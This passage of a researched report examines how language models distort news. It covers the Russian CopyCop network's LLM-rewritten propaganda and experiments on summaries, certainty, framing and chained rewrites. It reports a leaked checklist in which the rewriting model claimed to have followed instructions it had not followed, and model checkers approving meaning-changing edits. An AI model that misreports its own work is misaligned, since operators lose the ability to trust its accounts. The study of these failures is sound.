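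Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for the wider operation, though they disagree on how it relates to CopyCop. Recorded Future treats the two names as synonyms. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, instead describes CopyCop in a 2025 report as a network that takes a direct part in Storm-1516's operations. The report attributes 77 operations to Storm-1516 up to March 2025, and the French Foreign Ministry publicly blamed Russia for them in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). These operations spread invented scandals, often through staged or deepfake videos. Nearly everything else on the CopyCop sites is rewritten news.

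### French propaganda measured against the press

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of these rewrites. Its corpus, PROPAGIA, contains 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites, collected while the sites were already going offline. The study compares these with 2,385 articles that journalists wrote for 12 titles of the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. Both sets cover the year to 1 December 2025. The researchers chose the press articles by converting every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding the nearest matches to each propaganda article.

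| Measure | PROPAGIA | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 10% | 2.5% |

The objectivity score comes from VAGO, a program that counts words on fixed lists. It is

$$\text{objectivity}=\frac{O}{O+S}$$

where *O* counts names, numbers, dates and a few kinds of neutral but imprecise words, and *S* counts evaluative words and first-person pronouns. The subjectivity score uses only the evaluative words, and it differs much less between the two corpora. The propaganda therefore seems to be short of names and figures more than it is full of loaded words.

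Neither score measures truth. The false claim "Olena Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York" should score a perfect 1, because it contains two names, a place and a sum of money, and no evaluative words.

The researchers also cut each article into ten equal parts and had three models rate the mood of each part. All three rated the propaganda as more negative than the press, and a count of emotional words gave the same result. Only one model, the one trained specifically to judge sentiment, rated the propaganda as becoming more negative towards the end. Icard and colleagues quote an article on thefts of expensive bicycles that blames Macron's government for ignoring the thefts and so worsening an already critical economy. Linvill and Warren had noticed that DCWeekly's rewrites usually finished with a summarising paragraph, where a moral is easy to add.

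### Leaked notes and a ten-point checklist

Icard and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6, read every article to look for leaks. It flagged 238, about 9 percent, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 81 included a claim to a false identity, typically that of an expert with 30 years' experience, and most of those were on a single site. Another 42 contained stray English, and the remaining 115 contained comments on the task.

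Nobody checked these labels by hand, and the stray English is the weakest evidence. One example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also the standard text of a newsletter form on WordPress, the software that CopyCop sites ran on, so it may not have come from a language model. The comments on the task are much stronger evidence. One was a note that the original article did not mention Macron, which suggests that the operators' instructions mentioned him even when the source did not.

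The most revealing leak is a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The checklist gives the model's account of how it followed each of its instructions, and that account can be compared with the published article.

| Instruction | Drift it invites | What the article does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Extract the article, rewrite it in French, and change the wording but keep the essence | None intended | Tells the story twice, under two headings |
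| 4. Don't mention other media | Lost attribution | Names no outlet |
| 5. Condemn Macron | Addition, framing | Never mentions Macron |
| 6. Condemn Zelensky | Addition, framing | Says Zelensky's statements seem to contradict his promises |
| 7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership | Addition, framing | Criticises its secrecy and lack of innovation |
| 8. Focus on France's economic problems, if mentioned | Framing | Does not mention the French economy |
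| 9. Speak well of Putin | Addition, framing | Praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision" |
| 10. Don't write about people the source doesn't mention | Guards against addition | Unclear without the source |

The model's checklist marks a direct condemnation of Macron as added and cites the words "We firmly oppose", but in the article those words introduce a rejection of conspiracy theories. The checklist is therefore strong evidence of what the operators wanted, but not reliable evidence that the model did it. The tenth instruction also conflicts with several others whenever the source leaves out Zelensky or Putin, yet the checklist entry for it is only "Yes."

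### Chosen stories or distorted ones

The gap between PROPAGIA and the press can arise in two ways. The operators may have picked stories that were already vague, angry and short of sources, or the model may have made them so. If *s* is the average objectivity score of the articles that the operators started from, the measured gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.55-0.74}_{\text{gap}}=\underbrace{(s-0.74)}_{\text{choice of stories}}+\underbrace{(0.55-s)}_{\text{drift}}$$

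Nobody has measured *s*, the objectivity score of the sources. If the sources were as objective as the regional press, drift accounts for the whole gap. If they already scored 0.55, the rewriting had no net effect on this measure.

Choice of subject alone probably does not explain the propaganda's lower objectivity scores, because it scored lower in 19 of the 20 topics that the researchers compared. But the operators could have used worse sources within a topic. According to the checklist, the Maxwell article's source referred to *Le Point*, a mainstream news magazine, and to Qactus, a French conspiracy site. An article that cites Qactus would probably have scored badly even before a model rewrote it.

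Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes machine with human authorship and propaganda with ordinary journalism. They argue that the checklist partly solves the problem, because the differences they measured match what the operators had asked for. This argument is convincing for the political slant but less so for quotations, which they link to the instruction not to mention other media. A rewriter can follow that instruction by deleting a newspaper's name while still quoting a mayor. The instruction to change the wording is a more natural explanation for the lost quotations, and an honest paraphrase would lose them too. Models also shift an article's tone without being asked, so some of the drift in PROPAGIA may be unintentional.

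Matching each rewrite with its source would settle much of this, and it is possible because the operators tend to copy pictures along with the text. Linvill and Warren used pictures to find the Fox News originals. Recorded Future found images with Russian file names at *The Boston Times* and traced the images to articles on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. Icard and colleagues have collected the images from the PROPAGIA sites for a separate study.

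### Which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's claim about Llama 3, using a detection method called RAIDAR. It rests on the assumption that a model asked to improve a text will change machine-written text less than human writing, because the machine-written text already reads the way the model would have put it. The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both corpora, each with seven prompts such as "Polish this text in French." They scored how much of each text survived:

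$$\text{score}=1-\frac{d}{m}$$

Here *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the rewrite, and *m* is the number of characters in the longer of the two. Identical texts score 1. Changing "may cause" to "will cause" takes four edits, and the longer phrase has ten characters, so the score is 0.6.

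If a Llama 3 model wrote the propaganda, Llama 3 models should edit it less than they edit the press articles. All three Llama 3 models that Recorded Future had named did edit it less. Mistral and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, also edited it less, though nobody had suspected either, and the gap was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma edited the propaganda more than the press articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

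The researchers conclude that the operators used Llama 3 models and possibly Mistral ones as well. The result is compatible with that conclusion but is weak evidence for either family. The method has not singled out Llama 3 if its strongest signal comes from another family. Averaged over the seven models, the difference between the corpora accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation between articles, so the test is of little use for judging any single article. The study also lacks a control in which each model rewrites the press articles to test whether RAIDAR can identify the model used. For now, Dougan's script and the leaked cutoff date are better reasons to suspect Llama.

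### Few readers shared the rewritten articles

The rewritten articles seem to have attracted little attention. According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media as of early June 2024. In 2025 the company examined 35 new sites aimed at Americans. Only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or received a mention on social media, and the other 29 were just republishing reworded news.

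The fabricated stories spread much further. English-speaking users shared the Cartier story more than 20,000 times on X. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* counted 55.8 million views for five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, put the audience for 30 false claims about France and Germany in the hundreds of millions. View counts include people who scrolled past, but the difference is too large for that to matter. The operation has continued, and DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports 45 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025.

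Some of the fabrications also went through the rewriting software. In June 2025 *Silver City News*, a CopyCop site, published an "exclusive" about a supposed Russian plan for a massive attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and that its tone was "objective and factual".

The rewritten articles were mainly there to make the sites look like newspapers, so the operators had little need for people to share them. Crawlers collect pages whether or not anyone has read them, and they can collect many from a site that publishes every hour. When NewsGuard tested chatbots, several repeated the fabricated stories' false claims about France.

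## Experiments on a single rewrite

Studies of published rewrites can rarely show what the model changed, because the source is usually missing. In an experiment, researchers supply the source, write the prompt and choose the model, so they can compare each rewrite with the text it came from. They can also leave out any request for a slant, so that any drift comes from the model or the task.

### How researchers measure preserved meaning

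Most automatic checks start from facts. FActScore, a widely used one, has a language model split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make a single claim, and then checks every statement against a reference. When the reference is the source article, the result is the rewrite's fact precision:

$$\text{fact precision}=\frac{\text{claims in the rewrite that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the rewrite}}$$

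A question test instead checks whether the rewrite preserves information from the source. A person or a model writes questions that the source answers, and a model then answers them using only the rewrite. The score is the share of answers that match the source's.

The invented wire paragraph about the Pellworth cannery shows how the two can disagree. It contains nine atomic facts: about 40 workers fell ill, they worked at the Pellworth cannery in Tarrow, they fell ill on Tuesday, the health department reported it, inspectors think an ammonia leak may be the cause, they are still testing the air, the plant passed an inspection six months ago, Pellworth has closed it, and staff will still get paid. Suppose the question test has one question about each fact.

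| Invented rewrite | Fact precision | Question test |
|---|---|---|
| "Pellworth has closed its cannery in Tarrow after about 40 workers fell ill on Tuesday." | 4 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
| The whole paragraph, with "may have caused" changed to "caused" | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The first rewrite has perfect fact precision even though it omits the suspected leak and the staff's pay. The question test catches these omissions. The second rewrite drops only the word "may". The question "What do inspectors think made the workers ill?" has the same answer, "an ammonia leak", in both the source and the rewrite, so the question test misses the change. Fact precision catches it only if the checker treats "caused" and "may have caused" as different claims. Some question tests take their questions from the rewrite instead of the source, so they miss dropped facts, as fact precision does.

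Similarity scores compare wording and don't check facts. BERTScore, for example, converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarities. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three models paraphrase true and false claims about Covid-19 and American politics. Some paraphrases had a high BERTScore even though their sentiment had shifted, so a high similarity score does not show that a rewrite kept the tone.

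Tone and framing need their own classifiers. The simplest count words from fixed lists, as VAGO does. Others are models trained on labelled examples, or large language models given a prompt such as "classify this text as left, center or right". Researchers usually validate a classifier by comparing its labels with people's, though people often disagree about tone too.

### Dropped, added and altered facts

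Several web browsers now offer a button that summarises the open page. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested this feature on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, their software opened every article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and triggered the built-in summary without adding a prompt. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the article supported each summary sentence, contradicted it or left it unverifiable.

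| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5's labels agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 880 sentences. When the researchers read those sentences, they found that most of the inaccuracies were loose wording or added background that tended to be true. Less than 1 percent of all sentences were claims the model had made up. Earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union reported worse results, but they asked chatbots questions about the news, so the chatbots had to find and combine sources themselves. A rewriting pipeline gives the model one article, so the browser figures are the better guide.

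These figures measure only precision, so a summary that omitted an article's most important fact could still score 100 percent. The 880 sampled sentences came from 90 summaries, or about ten each. An average summary therefore contains about 1.7 sentences that the article does not fully support, and there is about one contradicted sentence for every four summaries.

The same kind of performance looks much worse when whole texts are counted. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarise 2,000 English news articles at roughly half their length. The models also retold each article as a story of about 200 words from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a neutral observer. Two models from the other companies then checked each output against its source for six kinds of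 distortion. The researchers set aside changes that the narrator's viewpoint justified, about a third of all those found.

| Distortion | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| A contested claim loses its attribution | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Important content disappears | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| New facts or judgements appear | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| A stated cause loses its link to the effect | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| The person who did the harm disappears | 1.4% | 8.3% |
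| Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first three rows are rough estimates, because some judges were far stricter than others. For additions to summaries, the standard deviation between judges was 32 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. But the table does not contradict the browser study. Xia and colleagues would count a ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence as 90 percent accurate, but that one sentence would be enough to put the summary in the third row.

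The prompt told the models not to invent facts, but the stories still drifted in ways that the summaries almost never did. One article reported a man's arrest for allegedly raping his former partner. In the retelling, the man invites the woman home and their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", wording that no longer makes anyone responsible. Of the distortions that clearly raised or lowered a perpetrator's responsibility, two-thirds lowered it. Stories narrated by a neutral observer were the most prone to this, lowering it in 35 of 42 cases.

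Checking for contradictions misses these changes because deleting an actor doesn't contradict the source. Park and colleagues audited 1,445 stories claim by claim and found 562 with no contradiction of the source. At least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34 percent of those 562, but both judges agreed in only 27 cases, or about 5 percent. Contradiction checks therefore do miss distortions, but how often is uncertain. Pipelines also rarely produce stories told by a victim's neighbour. Their typical output is closer to the summaries, where the likely errors are lost attribution, dropped content and additions.

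### Certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to news, measured changes in certainty. The researchers took 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and asked models to rewrite each one as if reporting it in *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which sentence in each pair was more certain, without being told which was the original. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted the pair as unchanged if it picked a different sentence each time.

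| Model | Certainty changed | Became more certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

The Claude and Gemini models mostly made claims firmer. They tended to adopt the phrasing of science journalism, such as "Researchers have" and "discovered", and dropped the hedges in the process. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Larger models did better in the Claude and Gemini families but not in the GPT family. The smaller models probably matter more for news rewriting, since a rewriting plugin may have a budget of only a few cents per article.

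By the same measure, 23.9 percent of human-written news sentences covering the same findings also changed how certain the finding sounded. This is close to the 18 percent of health stories that Sumner and colleagues found overstating a finding when the press release had not. The models changed certainty roughly two to three times as often as the journalists. But the comparison is loose, because the journalists were writing whole articles with their own aims and could have learned more about the research than one sentence contained.

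The absolute rates also depend on how small a difference counts. A pair counted as changed even if the judge rated one sentence only slightly more certain than the other. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, they agreed only weakly with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable way to measure something this imprecise. Readers would probably disagree about many of the shifts in the table.

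A single sentence may also be harder to rewrite faithfully than a passage. When the models summarised whole scientific abstracts, Belem and colleagues found changed certainty in 15 to 25 percent of the claims they could match to the original. However, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a greater imbalance than for single sentences. The researchers had not validated this version of the measure against human ratings, and it could not count dropped claims as changed.

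Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. When the researchers instructed five models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The instruction about certainty mainly balanced the direction of the changes, so that the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. That would remove the bias from an average over many articles, but about two in five rewrites would still give the reader the wrong degree of certainty.

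### Can another model catch the change?

A pipeline could add a second model that compares the rewrite with the source and rejects it if the meaning has changed. Kaliutau tested how well such a checker works on 80 passages, each with one planted edit that changed its certainty, frequency or precision, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams". Each passage had two versions. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In the second, a model reworded everything except the edited sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the source's meaning, and the correct answer was always no.

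| Judge | Wrongly approved, edit alone | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

On passages with usable answers for both versions, rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved an edit on its own and then rejected it in the reworded passage. In one case DeepSeek flagged the change from "often" to "always" but labeled it minor and approved the passage. The checklist, a short addition to the prompt, contained instructions to check qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims, among other things, and to reject any change in certainty. It removed nearly all the errors for three of the four judges.

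Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them. Some of the judges' approvals may therefore have been for other reasons, but if anything the extra changes make the approvals worse, because the judges had more to object to.

The study tested ways of checking scientific writing, using short explanatory passages written by language models. The weakness it found should carry over to news, because it doesn't depend on the subject. A judge that sees every sentence reworded has to decide which differences matter, and news copy is full of small words that matter, such as "allegedly" and "about". The percentages should not be applied to news rewriting in general, because every passage contained an error by design. They measure how often a checker misses a change, not how often a rewriter makes one. The study also did not try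 the checklist on sound paraphrases of whole passages. A checklist that rejected many of those would be a problem for a site that publishes every few minutes.

### Emotional language

Editing can change a text's tone even when the instruction is only to tidy it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

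The researchers counted emotional words using the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list of English words that people associate with particular emotions. The models increased the density of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and of negative words by 24 to 38 percent. The students' revisions typically changed either density by less than 5 percent.

Changes in grammar may partly explain why both positive and negative words increased, which would be odd if the models had simply made the essays more cheerful. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. This kind of lexicon assigns emotions to many adjectives but not to pronouns such as "it" and "they", so the change will raise scores in every emotional category. The essays did become denser and more formal, but the lexicon scores overstate the increase in feeling.

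Narrower instructions did not stop the drift. Models asked for minimal edits still used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the argument. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

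Students revising their own essays are a demanding baseline for a news rewriter, because people are usually attached to what they have written. A subeditor who turns agency copy into a tabloid story changes far more than 5 percent of its emotional words. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model will alter a text it was told to leave alone than that it will change news in the same way. Xia and colleagues measured news directly and found a change in the opposite direction.

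### News summaries that reduce anger and bias

The browser study compared the tone and political slant of each article with those of its three summaries. GPT-5.2 labelled slant, anger and fear, while a classifier trained on news labelled negativity.

| Feature | Articles with it whose summary had less | Articles without it whose summary had some |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
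| Left or right slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The pattern held in all three browsers, for left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, and across 19 topics from abortion to the war in Ukraine. This is the largest of the experiments on tone and the only one that tested products as the public uses them. It is strong evidence that an ordinary request for a summary makes political news calmer.

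Labelling errors do not explain the result. On a validation sample, GPT-5.2 agreed with people about slant 80 percent of the time, so it probably labelled some neutral articles as slanted. Those articles would seem to lose their slant if their summaries were labelled correctly. But random errors alone would move about as many articles into the neutral group as out of it. In an average browser, about 1,650 slanted articles had a less slanted summary, and only about 440 neutral articles had a slanted one. The result for fear is the least certain, because the two rates are closest and the labels agreed with people's only 74 percent of the time.

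Length probably explains part of this effect. A summary has room for the main facts, so it drops adjectives and angry quotations first. The summaries also dropped most clickbait and personal asides, and 78 percent of the most engaging articles became less engaging. A pipeline that writes full-length articles may not have the same effect, because it has room to keep the adjectives or add new ones.

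Reducing an article's slant also changes its meaning. If a summary leaves out a columnist's anger about a court ruling, readers learn less about what the columnist thinks, and Xia and colleagues note that tone can convey how urgent or important an event is. The softening was also uneven. The summaries softened 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6 percent of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9 and 33.3 percent. The researchers suspect that the articles express favourable and hostile stances differently, in which case the asymmetry would come from the sources and not from a bias in the model. Either way, a large collection of such summaries would contain less praise of Republicans relative to criticism than the original articles did, even if each summary was less slanted than its source.

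### Framing and the drift to the centre

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also found that models moved towards the political centre. They gave nine models 1,000 news articles, split equally between those labelled left, centre and right, and asked for summaries of about 100 tokens (somewhat fewer than 100 words) in four versions: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the political leaning of every summary.

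When a summary missed the requested slant, it was usually labelled centre and rarely the opposite side. Grok 4's summaries matched the requested slant 95 percent of the time for left and 83 percent for right. For Qwen 3, a small model with downloadable weights, the figures were 12 and 7 percent. Most models matched a left slant more often than a right one.

The faithful summaries bear more directly on unrequested drift, and they show much less. Gemini gave them the same label as the original article only about 38 to 44 percent of the time, which looks like a large loss of political character when random guessing would score 33 percent. But Gemini was nearly as bad at labelling the original articles. In a separate test on 12,000 complete articles, its Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce) was 0.205. With three equally common labels, this corresponds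 to an accuracy of

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\times0.205\approx0.47$$

The judge, Gemini, agreed with the reference labels 47 percent of the time when it read the whole article and about 40 percent of the time when it read a summary. Only the small gap between these figures can be due to the summaries. Gemini also overused the label "center" for complete articles, so its labelling caused some of the apparent drift to the centre. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the centrism to safety training, which is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

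Models look more prone to framing when their summaries are compared with human-written summaries instead of the original articles. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on XSum, a standard collection of BBC articles that each come with a one-sentence summary, and measured how often summaries contained framing, whichever side it favoured. The models' summaries often contained more framing than the BBC's, especially on science and public health. This result is compatible with the browser study, because a model's summary can contain less slant than the article but more than a careful editor's summary of it.

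### Rewriting for clicks

Operators who depend on advertising have a reason to ask for more engaging copy. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, tested whether that request changes how polarizing, or politically divisive, an article is. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite 13,508 widely shared articles from *The New York Times* twice, once to be more engaging and once to be less engaging. The same model scored every version from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how polarizing it was.

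| Version | Median engagement | Median polarization | Mean polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | 5.53 |
| More engaging | 9 | 7 | 5.89 |
| Less engaging | 3 | 3 | 3.09 |

The articles became more polarizing even though the request did not mention politics. The increase was modest, with the mean rising by only 0.36 on a scale where articles typically differ by more than 2. The median rose by a whole point partly because the scores are whole numbers. The *Times* articles were already engaging, so the model had little room to raise their engagement score. The opposite request had a much larger effect, and the articles whose engagement changed most also tended to change most in polarization.

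The same model wrote and judged the articles, which is a weakness because its scores may only reflect its own idea of a lively or dull article. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles partly address this. They correlated with the model's scores at 0.72 for polarization and 0.65 for engagement, and people also rated the more engaging articles as more polarizing, so the link between the two exists in human judgement as well. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, however, and newer models may handle the request differently. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on both goals at once, and it made articles more engaging without significantly raising polarization. An operator who does not care about polarization has no reason to train for both.

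### Why the experiments point in different directions

Much of the disagreement about tone comes from what each study asked the model to do, and to which text.

| Study | Source | Task | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Political news | Browser's summary | The article | Less anger and slant |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | BBC news | Summary | Human-written summary | Often more framing |
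| Cheng and colleagues | *New York Times* articles | More engaging version | The article | More divisive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Student essays | Revision | Student's own revision | More emotional words |
| Belem and colleagues | Scientific findings | News sentence | The finding | Usually more certain |

Each model seems to have a default register, fluent, impersonal and moderately confident, and to shift every text towards it unless prompted otherwise. This would explain most of these results. An angry column becomes calmer, a student's hesitant essay becomes more assured, and a hedged finding becomes firmer. Belem and colleagues found a similar pattern. Four of their five models made the least certain scientific sentences more certain in 50 to 75 percent of cases, and the most certain ones less certain in 20 to 50 percent. The shift towards certainty was more common, which suggests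 that the default register is closer to the confident end.

If this is right, the drift in a rewritten story depends on how much its source differs from what the model usually writes. Agency copy is already calm and impersonal, so there is little anger to remove. Its distinguishing features are hedges and attributions, which the summaries and news sentences in the experiments tended to lose. A partisan site's story would lose some of its anger, as the browser summaries did. None of these experiments tested agency copy with a rewriting plugin's actual prompt, so this remains a prediction.

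The choice of model affects certainty about as much as the prompt does, but the prompt has more effect on political polarization. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of similar shares of sentences but differed in the direction of the change. Changing one word of the prompt, from "more" to "less", moved the average *Times* article by nearly three points on the ten-point polarization scale.

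### Undoing a reframing

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) used 60 short news articles to test whether an editor or data cleaner could repair drift by asking another model to neutralise the text. A model first rewrote each article nine times to favour or disfavour someone in the story. It used loaded words, changed the grammatical subject or reordered the information, each at three strengths, while keeping the facts fixed and recording every edit. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and Kimi, then had to identify the framing and write a minimally framed version without seeing the original.

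The models kept the facts well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded edits. They reversed 7.1 percent when they correctly identified both the technique and its direction, and 4.9 percent otherwise. Letting them reason at length before answering made no consistent difference. The models also often reported framing in untouched articles. Kimi, the best at naming the technique, flagged 75 percent of them.

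Reordering was the hardest change to undo. The models reversed only 1 to 4 percent of these edits, but this part of the test is nearly impossible because a reader who has never seen the original cannot know which fact came first, and several orders may be equally neutral. Loaded words are a fairer test because a reader can recognise a word like "ploughed" as loaded without seeing the original. The models reversed only 4 to 8 percent of those edits. Once a reworded story has lost its link to the source, a reader may still be able to recover the facts from the text, but mostly not the original emphasis.

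## Experiments on chains of rewrites

Like the models in Liu's test, software that rewrites another site's rewrite never receives the original. It passes on the earlier version's omissions and changes, and adds changes of its own. Experiments on this process work like the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and then compare the last version with the first.

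### How quickly facts can disappear

> *This example is hypothetical.* An article contains 20 facts. Each rewrite keeps each remaining fact with probability 0.97, and no later rewrite restores a lost fact. The expected number of facts left after *n* rewrites is $20\times0.97^n$, which is 19.4 after one rewrite, 17.2 after five and 14.7 after ten.

Even if each rewrite loses less than one fact per article on average, ten rewrites in a row lose about a quarter of the article's facts. This calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost and that the loss rate is the same in every rewrite.

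*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on news. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as strictly factual, humorous or suitable for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 graded the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. A constant survival rate of about 94 percent per rewrite would produce that fall. At that rate, 11 of the 20 facts in the example would survive ten rewrites.

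Changing the style with each rewrite is realistic, since every site has its own style. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the scores also depend on how well it answered. It could have answered wrongly when the article still contained the answer, or answered correctly from its training data. Like other question tests, this one doesn't detect dropped hedges or invented additions.

### Translation there and back

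In the best-known chain experiment, *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a model translate each document from English into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short documents from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small. After each round, the researchers compared the English text with the original, using FActScore for the facts and several similarity measures for the wording.

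In one BBC story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama translated the story into Thai and back for 100 rounds. After two rounds it was nearly intact, though the car was now only damaged. By the tenth, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving the money. The figure 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car in pounds to a fine and then compensation in dollars.

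French caused the least damage and Thai the most, with German and Dutch close to French and Chinese closer to Thai. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less training text in the languages that did worst. The Vietnamese result supports this, since script alone does not explain why a language written in the Latin alphabet did worse than the three European ones.

Mohamed and colleagues summarise each chain's loss of facts as an "average gradient". For news, Llama's was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai, while Mistral's were −0.007 and −0.038. These cannot be average losses per round over the whole chain, because a loss of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would add up to 3.8, and the score can fall by only 1. A chain that passed through four languages also had a gradient of −0.038. Its score was down to 0.054 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth, so almost all the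 loss came in the first ten rounds. The researchers do not state which rounds they averaged. The gradients can be used to rank the languages, but not as a rate in the survival calculation.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random, the French chains did worse than with either model alone. The Thai chains did better than with Mistral alone but worse than with Llama, which suggests that the stronger model limited the damage. Adding a third model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, slowed the loss of facts in translation.

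Some real pipelines include translation, as on the French sites that Manach found republishing Politico and Euronews. Pipelines that work within one language are closer to the study's smaller test, in which models rephrased 30 of the BBC articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the meaning. The wording diverged quickly, while the facts disappeared more steadily and were still disappearing at the hundredth round. Llama again lost the least. Unlike in translation, the mixture of all three models did worst.

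### Temperature and stricter prompts

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. Mohamed and colleagues varied it in French chains with Llama. At temperatures close to zero, factual accuracy declined slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. At 1, the highest setting tested, it kept declining.

One of the test articles reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish football associations because fans booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, the sentence still described fines and booing. At a temperature of 0.5 the anthems had been "insulted", at 0.75 they were "deemed offensive", and at 1 the associations faced sanctions over unspecified "incidents".

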